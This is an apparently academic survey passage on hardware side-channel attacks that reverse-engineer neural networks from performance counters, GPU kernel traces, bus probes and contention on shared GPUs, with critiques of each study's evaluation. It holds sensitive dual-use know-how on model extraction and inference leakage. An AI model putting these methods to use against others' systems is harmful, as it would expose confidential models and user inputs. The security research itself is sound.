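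A classifier can then succeed by recognising particular layers. In the previous section's DenseNet measurements, one convolution read exactly 331,776 bytes from memory, the size of its weights. A classifier trained on this number could label that layer correctly in every later run without having learned anything about convolutions in general. The number would not help it with a network whose layers have other sizes.

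An unseen-network test keeps every run of certain networks out of the training data. Its difficulty depends on which networks the researchers hold out. For example, VGG-19 has three more convolutions than VGG-16, but they have the same shapes as convolutions already in VGG-16. A classifier trained on VGG-16 and tested on VGG-19 is therefore not tested on any new layer shapes. Holding out whole families of networks is stricter. Another option is to generate networks at random, as Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) did in *DNN Latency Sequencing* to evaluate an attack through a different side channel.

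Malware research again offers the closest parallel. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, found that several earlier studies had tested their classifiers on readings from the same programs used to train them. They point out that a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) can identify known programs perfectly without machine learning. They trained six kinds of classifier and found that the classifiers did worse on unseen programs than on new readings from programs used in training. Across 1,000 rounds of cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as the test set, more than 20% of the programs that the classifiers flagged as malicious were harmless.

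Their results also show how much a score can vary with the evaluation. They used the F1-score, which combines the share of malicious programs that the classifier catches with the share of flagged programs that are malicious. Their neural network scored 78.75% in the main results and 35.66% in cross-validation, while their random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, dropped only from 84.84% to 81.29%.

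Layer classification should be easier than malware detection. Zhou and colleagues argue that malice has no hardware signature, since ransomware and a privacy tool both encrypt files and differ only in who holds the key. Convolution and pooling layers, however, perform different computations. The malware results are therefore a reason to choose test methods carefully, but they don't imply that a layer classifier would fail on new networks.

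Kumar and colleagues say that their attack needs no prior knowledge of the victim's architecture. A test on networks left out of training would support this claim, but they do not explain in their abstract how they divided their data. If they split it randomly, the 90% result would show only that the classifier recognises layers from networks it was trained on. They released their traces publicly, so other researchers could run the stricter test if the traces identify the network each came from.

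### Recovering the input or the answer

Other researchers have used CPU counters to infer what kind of input a known network is processing. In *How Secure are Deep Learning Algorithms from Side-Channel based Reverse Engineering?*, Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested whether counts depend on the category of the input image. They built two convolutional networks in TensorFlow, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and one for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and ran them on an Intel Xeon E5-2690 processor. An evaluator with administrator rights recorded the events of each network's process while it classified images. The MNIST images showed the digits 1 to 4, and the CIFAR-10 images showed aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats.

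For each event, they compared the categories in pairs with a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference. Cache misses differed significantly in all six pairs from each data set. By their figures, branches differed in only three of the twelve pairs at the usual 5% threshold. Even if there were no real differences, twelve independent tests at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. After a strict correction for the number of tests, eleven of the twelve cache-miss differences remain significant, but none of the branch differences do.

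A significant difference between averages doesn't mean that an attacker can read off the digit from one run. The average number of cache misses ranged from roughly 8.35 to 8.55 million across the four digits, a spread of a little over 2%. The t-values give an idea of how much the categories overlap. With $n$ images in each category, the distance between two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

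$$d \approx |t|\sqrt{2/n}$$

MNIST has about 1,000 test images per digit, so the t-value of 40.5 for the digits 2 and 3, the easiest pair to separate, gives $d \approx 1.8$. If the counts follow bell curves of equal width, an attacker who knows that the image is one of these two digits could guess correctly about 82% of the time from a single count. For the digits 1 and 4, the t-value was 2.5, so $d$ is about 0.11 and the attacker would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

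The cause of the differences is also unclear. Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest that images of different categories activate different neurons and so affect the cache and the branch predictor differently, but ordinary matrix routines do the same multiplications and read the same memory addresses whether or not a value is zero. The counts also cover much more than the network's arithmetic. On their poster, the counts for one digit include 12.1 billion instructions and 16.2 billion cycles, more than five seconds on one core at 3 GHz. A typical digit classifier needs millions of operations, so most of this activity very likely came from starting TensorFlow and loading the network. If the evaluator measured one category after another, slow changes in the machine's state could also have produced differences between categories. Measuring the images in random order would rule this out.

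Majumdar, Samavatian and Teodorescu (2022), in *Characterizing Side-Channel Leakage of DNN Classifiers though Performance Counters*, tried to recover a network's output class, assuming an attacker who knows the architecture but not the input. They ran VGG16 on ImageNet photographs and DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images, using TensorFlow on an Intel Core i5. While the final layer ran, they recorded first-level cache misses, mispredicted branches and the energy use of the processor cores as time series, which preserve changes within the layer that a single total for the whole run would lose. They divided each series into windows and calculated the mean, standard deviation and slope of each window. They then trained a separate classifier for each kind of measurement to predict the output class from these features.

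| Measurement, VGG16 | 10 classes | 50 classes, trained on one trace | 50 classes, trained on four traces | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 93% | 61.7% | 68.8% | over 50% |
| First-level cache misses | 84% | 52.85% | 61.21% | 46.25% |
| Branch mispredictions | 76% | 51.25% | 55.1% | 37.11% |
| Random guess | 10% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

In their results section, Majumdar and colleagues report 84% for cache misses and 76% for branches, as in the table. The order of measurements in their introduction would swap these two figures, but cache misses also score higher than branches in all the 50-class tests. The best of the three results, 93%, comes from power readings, so it doesn't show how well event counters work on their own.

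They also report 99% accuracy for a combination of the three classifiers on 10 classes, but this figure relies on an "oracle" that chooses which classifier to trust for each image, which a real attacker would not have. If three classifiers had the accuracies in the table and made independent errors, the same method would reach 99.7%, because at least one of them would nearly always be right.

Accuracy on DenseNet was lower, at up to 50% on ten classes. The CIFAR-10 images are about 1/49 the size of the ImageNet ones, so the network finishes sooner and produces fewer readings. When Majumdar and colleagues recorded the last 30 layers instead of only the final one, the accuracy from cache misses more than doubled, and the oracle combination reached 62%. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* also targets the output class, but through the shared cache instead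 of counters. Its attack did best on MobileNet v1, where it identified the class 75.6% of the time when choosing among all classes.

The data split is a concern here too. Majumdar and colleagues collected five traces for every image. They describe the test inputs as unseen in the introduction, but in the methods section they say that the test traces were unseen during training, which is a weaker condition. If one trace of a photograph was in the training set and another in the test set, the classifier could have recognised the photograph instead of its class. The 50-class experiment, which used between one and four traces for training, is compatible with either reading. They call this an initial study and say that the cause of the correlation needs further investigation.

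*TranScope* (2026) suggests one way the values in a computation can affect the counts. It compares counts for inputs that were in a model's training data with counts for inputs that were not. For ViT-base, an image model with 86 million parameters, on a newer Intel server processor, the floating-point assist separated the two groups best. This event occurs when the processor uses a slower internal routine to handle an awkward number, typically one extremely close to zero. The distance between the groups was $d = 2.52$, enough to classify about 90% of single measurements correctly under the same bell-curve assumption. For BERT-tiny, a small language model on an older processor, the best events were related to looking up memory addresses, and $d$ was only 0.75 to 0.82. Total cycle counts did not separate the groups for either model.

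*TranScope* counts an event as informative if $d$ is at least 0.5 and the p-value is at most 0.15. This threshold is loose for an experiment that screens many events, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance. The floating-point assist result is less likely to be, because its effect is so large.

### Inputs as noise for a layer classifier

When identifying layer types, any variation in the counts caused by the input is noise. Whether it matters depends on how far apart the counts for different layer types are. In the previous section's example, the fully connected layer moved 38 times as many cache lines as the convolution, so a 2% variation between images would make no difference. Batch normalisation and ReLU are much closer. In the DenseNet example, normalisation reads 3,072 bytes of parameters on top of 602,112 bytes of input, an extra 0.5%. A 2% variation would hide this difference,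 and the classifier would have to rely on the number of instructions per value.

The input has a larger effect when it changes the amount of work. Some models that take both images and text cut a picture into a grid of tiles according to its proportions and add one view of the whole picture. *Shape and Substance* explains that a grid of $m \times n$ tiles gives the model $mn + 1$ pieces to process. A picture that fits in one tile produces two pieces and a picture that needs a 2×2 grid produces five, so the image-processing layers do two and a half times as much work. A classifier that relies on total counts could mistake this for a network with larger layers. Ratios such as cache misses per instruction are more stable, but they can still change. If the software processes all the pieces together, they act like a larger batch, which makes fully connected layers look more like convolutions.

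An attacker who can run the model at will can avoid most of this noise by using the same input every time, as Anwar and colleagues did with blank inputs, or by averaging over many inputs. An attacker who can only observe other people's use of the model has to train the classifier on varied inputs and accept the overlap between similar layers.

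## Experiments with complete GPU kernel traces

A GPU kernel trace is the most favourable kind of counter data for an attacker, because it separates the measurements by kernel and keeps the kernels in order. An aggregate profile does not preserve that order, and an observer of CPU counters has to find the layer boundaries in a stream of readings.

Hu, Liang and colleagues used complete GPU kernel traces to recover whole architectures in *DeepSniffer*, the 2020 conference version of their 2019 paper. They note that an earlier attempt to infer an architecture from a model's outputs alone took 40 GPU-days for a chain of seven layers, even though the attacker already knew the number and types of the layers. Their method first predicts the sequence of layer types, then works out which layers feed into which, and finally estimates the layers' sizes.

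### Measured features and assumed probes

The attacker in *DeepSniffer* has physical possession of a device that contains a GPU and a confidential network. One device is enough, because every unit with the same model has the same architecture. The attacker attaches probes to the PCIe bus, which connects the CPU to the GPU, and to the memory bus, which connects the GPU to its own memory. The probes record addresses but not data, so encrypting the data doesn't stop the attack. In a weaker version, the attacker uses electromagnetic emissions to learn how long each kernel takes and how much it reads and writes, but can't get addresses.

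In their experiments, Hu and colleagues ran networks in PyTorch on the K40 GPU and used nvprof, an NVIDIA profiler, in place of bus probes.

| Feature of each kernel | Source in the experiments | Assumed source in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Profiler | PCIe messages when a kernel starts and finishes |
| Bytes read and written | Profiler | Requests on the memory bus, or electromagnetic emissions |
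| Ratio of input to output | Calculated from this kernel's writes and the previous kernel's | Same calculation |
| Distance back to the kernels that produced its input | Attributed to the profiler | Addresses on the memory bus |

The last row is doubtful. The 2019 paper includes the memory request trace in the data that nvprof provided, but performance counters hold totals, so they can't supply a list of addresses. The 2020 paper mentions performance counters only for durations and for read and write volumes. Either way, the results show what these features reveal if a probe recovers them as cleanly as a profiler does, but they don't show that a probe can.

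### Why layers and kernels don't match one to one

Hu and colleagues report that a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and that a single convolution can account for more than ten. At the time, NVIDIA's cuDNN library had seven convolution algorithms and chose among them while the program ran. Two convolutions in the same VGG network used different sets of kernels, and the choice could also change over time for the same model. An attacker therefore can't recover the number of layers by dividing the number of kernels by a constant.

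Two regularities help in inferring layer types from a kernel trace. First, the GPU runs kernels in an order that follows the structure of the network, and where the network branches, it finishes one branch before it starts the next. Second, designers build networks from repeated blocks. A block usually starts with a convolution or fully connected layer, often continues with normalisation, and then has an activation and sometimes pooling.

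These habits can resolve cases where a kernel's own measurements are ambiguous. Suppose the measurements alone give ReLU a probability of 55% and normalisation 45%, and in the training networks normalisation follows a convolution four times as often as ReLU does. Just after a convolution, the odds of normalisation against ReLU become $0.45 \times 0.8$ to $0.55 \times 0.2$, which makes normalisation more likely, at about 77%.

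### Decoding the layer sequence

Hu and colleagues treat the task like speech recognition. A speech recogniser must turn many short slices of sound into a shorter sequence of letters or words, with no markers showing which slices belong to which letter or word. Here, kernels correspond to the slices of sound and layers to the letters or words.

The predictor is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. For each kernel, it assigns a probability to each of seven layer types, which do not include attention. The seven types are convolution, fully connected, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation (which joins arrays).

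A standard technique called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns these probabilities into a layer sequence. It adds a "blank" label for kernels that start no new layer. To read off a sequence, it merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks, so the labels "convolution, convolution, blank, normalisation, ReLU" for five kernels become three layers. Many labellings lead to the same sequence, and CTC adds up their probabilities. If $X$ is the trace of $T$ kernels, $L$ is a layer sequence and $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability of label $\pi_t$ at kernel $t$, then

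$$P(L \mid X) = \sum_{\pi \to L}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t)$$

where the sum covers every labelling $\pi$ that reduces to $L$.

For example, suppose a convolution runs as two kernels, and the predictor gives each of them a 60% chance of "convolution" and a 40% chance of "blank". Three labellings reduce to a single convolution, with probabilities of 36%, 24% and 24%, for a total of 84%. The attacker never has to match kernels to layers, even in the training data. Training minimises $-\log P(L^* \mid X)$, where $L^*$ is the true sequence, and a search then looks for the most probable sequence in a new trace.

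Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks, varying both the connections and the layer sizes, and set aside a fifth for validation. They then tested the predictor on well-known designs such as VGG, ResNet and NASNet, which it had not seen in training. The CPU studies lacked this kind of test. But the test networks ran on the same GPU and software as the training networks. The predictor also learned which layers usually follow which from the generator's templates, so it may be less accurate on networks with an unusual layer order.

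### Error rates and noise

The error measure is the layer error rate (LER). It counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the predicted sequence $L$ into the true one $L^*$, and divides it by the length of the true sequence:

$$\text{LER} = \frac{\text{ED}(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

Suppose the true sequence is "convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, ReLU, pooling, fully connected", and the prediction omits the first normalisation layer. One insertion repairs it, so the LER is 1/8, or 0.125. A position-by-position comparison would find only the first layer correct, because every later layer has shifted by one place. The LER can exceed 1 if the prediction contains many extra layers.

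The average LER was about 0.06 on random networks whose layers form a simple chain. With the weaker electromagnetic features, it rose to 0.07 for networks with skip connections and 0.12 for networks with both skip connections and concatenations. Adding the address information lowered these to 0.06 and 0.10, so most of the information about layer types comes from durations and volumes.

The table gives results for four known networks. The layer counts include every normalisation, activation and addition, and the last column is the product of the two columns before it.

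| Network | LER | Layers to label | Mistakes implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, with normalisation | 0.017 | 58 | 1 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.040 | 124 | 5 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.067 | 344 | 23 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.068 | 514 | 35 |

NASNet, whose branching design came from an automated search, had the highest LER, at 0.144. Even a low error rate leaves dozens of mistakes in a large network, but many would be easy to fix by hand in a ResNet, which repeats the same few blocks, so a wrong layer stands out. Hu and colleagues report that the mistakes mostly involve missing or extra normalisation and ReLU layers. In the predicted sequence they print for ResNet-34, both mistakes are an extra ReLU just before an addition. That sequence has one block fewer than the standard network and two mistakes instead of five, so it may not be the one they scored.

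To measure how much layer order contributes to accuracy, *DeepSniffer* compares the sequence model with the single-kernel classifier. The classifier's error rate rose from 0.18 on simple chains to 0.5 on networks with complex connections, while the sequence model's rose only from 0.065 to 0.104. Much of *DeepSniffer*'s accuracy therefore depends on how predictable network designs are, as well as on the hardware.

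Hu and colleagues also added random noise to the read and write volumes of the validation networks. The LER was 0.08 both without noise and with 5% noise, 0.09 with 10% and 0.16 with 30%. They conclude that dummy memory traffic would be a weak defence. However, the test altered only the volumes and left every kernel in the trace, in the right place. A real probe might miss a kernel or split one in two, and the test did not measure how such errors would affect the predictor.

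### Connections and sizes

The second stage finds the connections by looking for data that one layer writes and a later layer reads. During inference, a network's weights and input image never change, so only the arrays passed between layers produce this pattern. If $R_i$ is the set of addresses that layer $i$ reads and $W_j$ is the set that an earlier layer $j$ writes, the method connects $j$ to $i$ whenever the two sets overlap. If a layer still has no successor, the method connects it to the next layer in the sequence.

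Caches hide some of this traffic, but a partial overlap is enough, and the most informative layers often miss the cache. On the K40, additions missed on more than 98% of reads and concatenations on more than 50%, because their inputs had usually left the cache before the GPU finished the other branches. An attacker with counter totals but no addresses can't carry out this stage, and Hu and colleagues limit that attacker to networks that form a simple chain.

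The third stage starts from the ReLU layers. Since nearly all their reads reached memory, the volume a ReLU reads is close to the size of its input. That size also helps determine the sizes of the neighbouring layers, because one layer's output is the next layer's input.

The size estimates for ResNet-18 were very accurate. The first ReLU handles 64 channels of 112×112 numbers, a total of 802,816, and the estimate was 803,008. The published estimates for the later blocks are too high by either 192 or 264 numbers, an error of about 1% even for the smallest arrays.

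An accurate total doesn't determine the shape, however. An array of 200,704 numbers could be 64 channels of 56×56, 256 channels of 28×28 or 16 channels of 112×112. The method narrows the choice with the rule that links a convolution's input height to its output height,

$$H_{out} = \left\lfloor \frac{H_{in} + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where $K$ is the filter width, $P$ is the padding and $S$ is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. It assumes square arrays and a step of one, and tries the common filter widths. Several combinations usually remain, and Hu and colleagues simply picked among them at random.

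### What the recovered design was worth

Hu and colleagues tested whether an imperfect copy is still useful by using it to craft adversarial inputs against a victim model, ResNet-18. The attack was targeted, meaning each altered image had to make the victim give one particular wrong answer. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of ten classes, and prepared the alterations on groups of four substitute models. An image that fools all four is more likely to fool the victim.

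| Substitute models | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Mixed designs | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Four versions of the recovered architecture | 75.9% |

The 2020 paper's main comparison is between 75.9% with the recovered design and 14.6% to 25.5% for an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture. An attacker who knew only that the victim was some kind of ResNet would already have reached 43%. Knowing the family therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, and recovering the design layer by layer accounts for the remaining 33 percentage points. The four recovered versions differed in size from the victim, so the order of the layers and their connections seem to matter more than exact dimensions. These results all come from one small victim network.

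### Operator fusion

*DeepSniffer* deals with one layer that runs as several kernels. Operator fusion creates the opposite problem, in which a compiler merges several layers into one kernel. Fusion saves time by keeping intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back.

The 3×3 convolution from the earlier worked example has 64 input and 64 output channels and a 56×56 map. If normalisation and ReLU follow it as separate kernels, the three layers move about 5.0 MB to and from memory. A fused kernel moves about 1.75 MB, the same as the convolution alone, because it normalises each convolution output and sets negative values to zero before writing the result to memory.

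Normalisation and ReLU add at most 0.6 million operations to the convolution's 231.2 million, an increase of 0.3%. The compiler can often remove the normalisation step by folding its multiplication and addition into the convolution's weights and bias before the program runs. The fused kernel then has nearly the same operation count, memory traffic and arithmetic intensity as a plain convolution. Fusion also removes the separate ReLU kernel, which was easy to recognise from its equal reads and writes and which *DeepSniffer* uses as the starting point for its size estimates.

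Fusion also breaks an assumption of CTC, which can output at most one layer per kernel. If 20 fused kernels contain 60 layers, no labelling of the trace can produce the true layer sequence, so that sequence has zero probability and the training loss $-\log P(L^* \mid X)$ is infinite.

An attacker can get round this problem by labelling fewer types of layer. In *NeurObfuscator*, Li, He and colleagues (2021) replicated the *DeepSniffer* attack to test a defence. They compiled networks with TVM and profiled them on two newer NVIDIA GPUs. Because TVM normally merges normalisation and ReLU into the layer before them, they labelled only convolutions, fully connected layers, max pooling and softmax. They generated 6,000 random networks for small images and 6,000 for large ones, and trained predictors of five sizes on three sets of measurements.

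| Measurements for each kernel | LER, small images (GTX 1660) | LER, large images (RTX 3090) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles only | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 |
| Cycles and memory reads and writes | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 |
| All of these plus cache counters | 0–0.013 | 0–0.004 |

On this reduced task, cache counters made the predictions almost perfect. These scores come from random networks made by the same generator as the training networks, which are an easier test than known designs. When Li and colleagues tested VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 with large images, the predictors without cache counters performed poorly, but the three they selected from those with cache counters still had error rates near zero.

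They also estimated how many input and output channels each convolution had, using about 50,000 traces. With cache counters, the relative errors in the two numbers added up to about 2% on average. With cycles alone, the combined error was 16% for large images and 46% for small ones.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks*, tried the harder task of recovering the layers hidden by fusion. They say that earlier methods fail on networks optimised by TVM. Their first phase predicts the operations in a trace, using a recurrent network with attention components that learns how TVM fuses operations within and between layers. For the fused kernel above, a correct prediction would include all three operations. The second phase infers the layers from these operations by learning how operations and layers follow one another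 over time. They also encode the sequences in a new way, because existing methods had trouble converging when trained on fused networks. One reason may be that CTC allows at most one layer per kernel.

The paper reports that its framework outperforms earlier techniques and is the first to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks. The abstract gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the method recovers a fused layer correctly. It also doesn't separate what is measured from what is inferred from patterns in the training data. If nearly every convolution in the training networks comes with normalisation and ReLU, a predictor can add those two layers by default and usually be right. A fairer test would include networks that leave them out at random.

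Hu and colleagues suggested that the optimisations TVM makes when compiling a network might make their attack harder. But when Li and colleagues ran TVM's automatic tuning on one convolution with three different search lengths, it settled on the same program each time. An attacker can therefore compile networks with the same tool on the same kind of GPU and learn what traces to expect, although fusion still removes detail from them.

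### Weight traffic on an accelerator

Chips designed for neural networks can leak information through a single counter. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) assumed in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* that the owner had encrypted both the data and the memory addresses. This encryption hides what the chip reads and from where, but not how much it reads or when.

An accelerator's internal memory is too small for a whole network, so the chip loads each layer's weights in pieces called tiles. The software picks the tile size that makes each layer run fastest. Memory traffic therefore arrives in bursts, one per tile, whose size and number depend on the layer's dimensions.

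Banerjee and colleagues ran VTA, an open accelerator design, on a reconfigurable chip at 100 MHz. They added a counter for the bytes the accelerator read and sampled it 250,000 times a second, or once every 400 clock cycles. The attacker is a malicious hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among its users. A cloud provider might legitimately use such a counter to share bandwidth fairly among customers.

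One program searched the trace for layer boundaries, and another classified the segments between them. The table gives the boundary detector's precision (the share of reported boundaries that were real) at the setting where it found every real boundary. The last two columns give the share of layers labelled correctly, first from duration alone and then from the bandwidth trace with the best of three classifiers.

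| Network | True boundaries | Boundary precision | Labels correct, duration only | Labels correct, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 11 | 1 | 95.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 23 | 0.64 | 89.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 36 | 0.72 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 52 | 0.33 | 82.4% | 87.7% |

In their text, Banerjee and colleagues give a less favourable figure for the first step, 73.9% of boundaries detected across the six networks. Over all layers, the best classifier was 95.3% accurate, compared with 82.6% for duration alone.

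The classifier was given perfect boundaries, so these figures overstate how well the two steps work together. For ResNet-50, the detector reported about two false boundaries for every real one, which would split many layers into fragments before classification. Banerjee and colleagues attribute these errors to the ResNets' very short layers and to the width of the boundary search window, which they did not tune.

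Their attacker has also measured every possible combination of layer and tile size in advance. Choosing from that list, one layer at a time, is closer to closed-set identification than to recognising a kind of layer in a new network. Even so, the experiment shows that an observer can learn a good deal about a small network without kernel names, addresses or a range of hardware events.

### From clean traces to shared devices

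The GPU results, like others obtained under a profiler, are close to an upper limit. Li and colleagues gave the attacker an accurate trace to study the strongest case, and acknowledge that real side channels produce noisy traces. Their profiler relied on replay and marked where every kernel began and ended. The near-zero error rates therefore show that the counts contain enough information to identify the main layers of these networks, but not how much of that information an attacker could collect.

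Sharing a GPU would change the trace in ways that none of these experiments tested. Another user's kernels could run between the victim's, or run at the same time and compete for the same cache. A sequence model trained on one network at a time would treat both programs as a single network. The 30% noise test in *DeepSniffer* doesn't cover this case, since it neither added kernels nor changed their order. An attacker who could read only their own program's counters would not have such a trace.

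## Experiments with an observer sharing the GPU

An observer who can read only their own program's counters has to infer the victim's work from contention, which is competition between programs for shared hardware. In a shared cache, for example, contention shows up as extra misses in the observer's counts. The observer's program repeats the same work, so a change in its counts suggests that something else is using the device. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (*Rendered Insecure*, 2018) used such changes to infer part of a neural network's design.

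### How a neighbour's layer changes the observer's counts

On an NVIDIA GPU, threads run on units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units and small caches. All the SMs share a second-level cache and the main memory. The Tesla K40, for example, has 15 SMs and a 1.5 MB second-level cache. Two programs running at the same time therefore compete for the second-level cache and memory wherever their threads are, but they compete for arithmetic units only if they have threads on the same SM.

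The convolution and the fully connected layer from the earlier worked example show what an observer might see. Suppose again that the device performs 32 operations and moves 4 bytes per cycle, and that its cache holds 1.5 MB. The observer keeps 1 MB of data in the cache and rereads all of it every 100,000 cycles. The fully connected layer, working on a single input, streams its weights through the cache at the full 4 bytes per cycle, so 400,000 bytes arrive between readings. If they displace old data evenly, two thirds of the displaced data is the observer's, and the observer counts about 4,200 misses of 64 bytes each. The convolution spreads its 1.75 MB over 7.2 million cycles, so about 24,000 bytes arrive between readings and the observer counts about 250 misses.

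The observer's misses depend on how fast the victim moves data, so some layer types look alike. ReLU and pooling, like the fully connected layer, are limited by memory and would cause about 4,200 misses per reading. In this example, only duration distinguishes them from the fully connected layer. The ReLU on the 56×56 map lasts 4 readings, and the fully connected layer lasts 168. But a ReLU on a much larger map could last as long as a small fully connected layer.

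Contention for arithmetic units adds a second signal. The convolution uses all of the device's arithmetic capacity, while the fully connected layer uses about 6%, so the observer's own calculations should stall far more often when they run alongside a convolution. NVIDIA's counters include one for stalled instructions.

An attacker on a CPU can often work out which part of a cache the victim used. Naghibijouybari and colleagues consider this virtually impossible on a GPU, where thousands of threads share small caches and any of them could have displaced a given piece of data, so they rely on totals instead. They also point out that a GPU often runs both branches of an "if" statement for a group of threads, which hides differences that an attacker could measure on a CPU.

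### Time slicing and simultaneous execution

Two programs can share a GPU by running at the same time or by taking turns, which is called time slicing and is the default on NVIDIA GPUs. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware scheduler that works through a list of programs and gives each one the whole device for a short period. The victim can't disturb the observer's work during the observer's own slice. At its next turn, the observer can infer something about the victim's activity from how long it waited and how much of its data is still in the cache.

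Both clues combine the effects of everything the victim did in its slice. If the slice lasts 1 ms and the victim's layers take 0.1 ms each, one reading covers ten layers. The cache clue also stops increasing once the victim has evicted all of the observer's data. In the example above, this happens soon after 375,000 cycles, when the fully connected layer has moved enough data to fill the cache. One million cycles of memory-limited work would therefore leave the cache in much the same state as five million.

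NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs kernels from different programs simultaneously when the GPU has enough free resources, so an observer can take readings while a victim's layer is still running. Each reading covers the whole run of one observer kernel and includes the effects of everything else running during that time. A victim's layer that is shorter than the observer kernel therefore shares its reading with the layers before and after it. The observer's program also slows the victim down, so layers last longer than they would if the victim ran alone. A classifier trained on profiler traces recorded without an observer would therefore receive durations unlike those in its training data, as well as counts that measure the victim's activity only indirectly.

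### Counting the neurons in one layer

In one experiment in *Rendered Insecure*, an observer and a neural network shared a GPU simultaneously through MPS. Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed that the leaks existed on three NVIDIA GPUs from different generations but reported results only for the GeForce GTX 745, a desktop card. The victim was a program from the Rodinia GPU benchmarks that runs back-propagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. The observer tried to infer the number of neurons in the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536.

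The observer's program launched one kernel after another, with threads on every SM. Some threads exercised the caches, others the memory or the arithmetic units, so that the victim would interfere with at least some of them. The observer collected one set of counter values per kernel, over 100 kernels. For each counter, the researchers calculated the minimum, maximum, slope, average and standard deviation of the series, and two measures of the shape of its distribution. They trained classifiers on these summaries, using ten runs for each input size.

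The most useful counters measured writes to and reads from main memory, cache throughput, stalled instructions and second-level cache misses. This fits how the work grows with layer size. If the next layer's width stays the same, an input layer with 65,536 neurons has 1,024 times as many weights to read and update as one with 64.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 81.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
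| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Random forest | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.5% |

The best classifier compared each run with the three most similar runs in its training data. When it predicted a size, it was correct 88.6% of the time on average. The paper doesn't list the sizes, which makes the score harder to judge. If each size was double the previous one, there were 11 sizes and 110 runs, and random guessing would be correct 9% of the time.

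The classifier chose each size from a list of known sizes. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, so the training data would normally have included other runs with the same size as the test run. They did not test whether the classifier could estimate a size absent from the training data.

The experiment also provides little evidence about layer types. The observer recovered one number in a program whose other details stayed fixed, although the introduction to *Rendered Insecure* describes the attack as reconstructing the internal structure of a neural network. Apart from the slope, the summaries discard the order of the readings, which an observer would need to recover a layer sequence. In *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, the journal version, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) call this attack a proof of concept and say they believe the same principles could extend to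 arbitrary models. By then they had reported their findings to NVIDIA, which published a security advisory.

In the journal version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues also tested time slicing by running many very short observer kernels that would alternate with the victim's, and found that the victim's model parameters affected the observer's counts. They explain that switching between programs imposes a penalty on the next kernel, mainly in its cache and memory counts. They give no accuracy for this experiment, so it shows that a signal exists but not how much an observer could learn from it.

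Leaky DNN, the context-switch attack mentioned earlier, also relies on time slicing. Mohammadi and colleagues list leftover register states and timing effects as possible leaks when a GPU switches programs. They add that Leaky DNN recovered layer dimensions, which is much more than one input size, but they give no error rate in their overview of leakage sources.

### What repeated passes add

Most experiments with a shared GPU observe training, and training gives an observer many more chances than a single inference. A training program runs the same layers thousands of times with different data. If the observer can tell where each pass begins, they can average the readings from the same point in every pass. Random errors then partly cancel out, and the distance between two layer types, measured in standard deviations, grows with the number of passes $n$:

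$$d_n = d_1\sqrt{n}$$

Suppose the measurements for two layer types are only half a standard deviation apart in one pass. If both sets of measurements follow bell curves of equal width, an observer choosing between the two types would be right about 60% of the time. Averaging over 100 passes increases the separation to 5 standard deviations, and the observer would be right more than 99% of the time. This assumes the errors are independent between passes and the victim's layers take the same time in every pass.

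A busy inference service repeats the same layers, as training does, but its requests arrive at irregular times, and it may combine different numbers of them into a batch, which changes the counts. After the forward pass, training also has to calculate how each convolutional layer's weights and input affected the error, which inference doesn't do. Each of these two calculations is about as large as the original convolution. A classifier built from measurements of training therefore won't necessarily work on inference, or vice versa.

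In *Rendered Insecure*, the observer's kernels covered one whole execution of the victim's kernel and the classifier worked on a summary of that recording, so repetition probably doesn't explain the result.

### Virtual machines without counters

Cloud providers often separate customers by giving each one a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. With a virtualised GPU, each machine has its own drivers and libraries, and the machines share only the physical chip. Liu, Wei and colleagues, in *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (2019), note that such machines typically can't read the GPU's performance counters. Their observer instead ran a small kernel repeatedly and used its running time as a "low-resolution" substitute for a counter.

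The experiments used the graphics unit built into an Intel desktop processor (the HD530), shared by time slicing. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs also used time slicing at the time, whereas AMD's gave each virtual machine its own set of cores. With separate cores, two virtual machines wouldn't compete for arithmetic units, but they could still compete for any memory or cache they shared.

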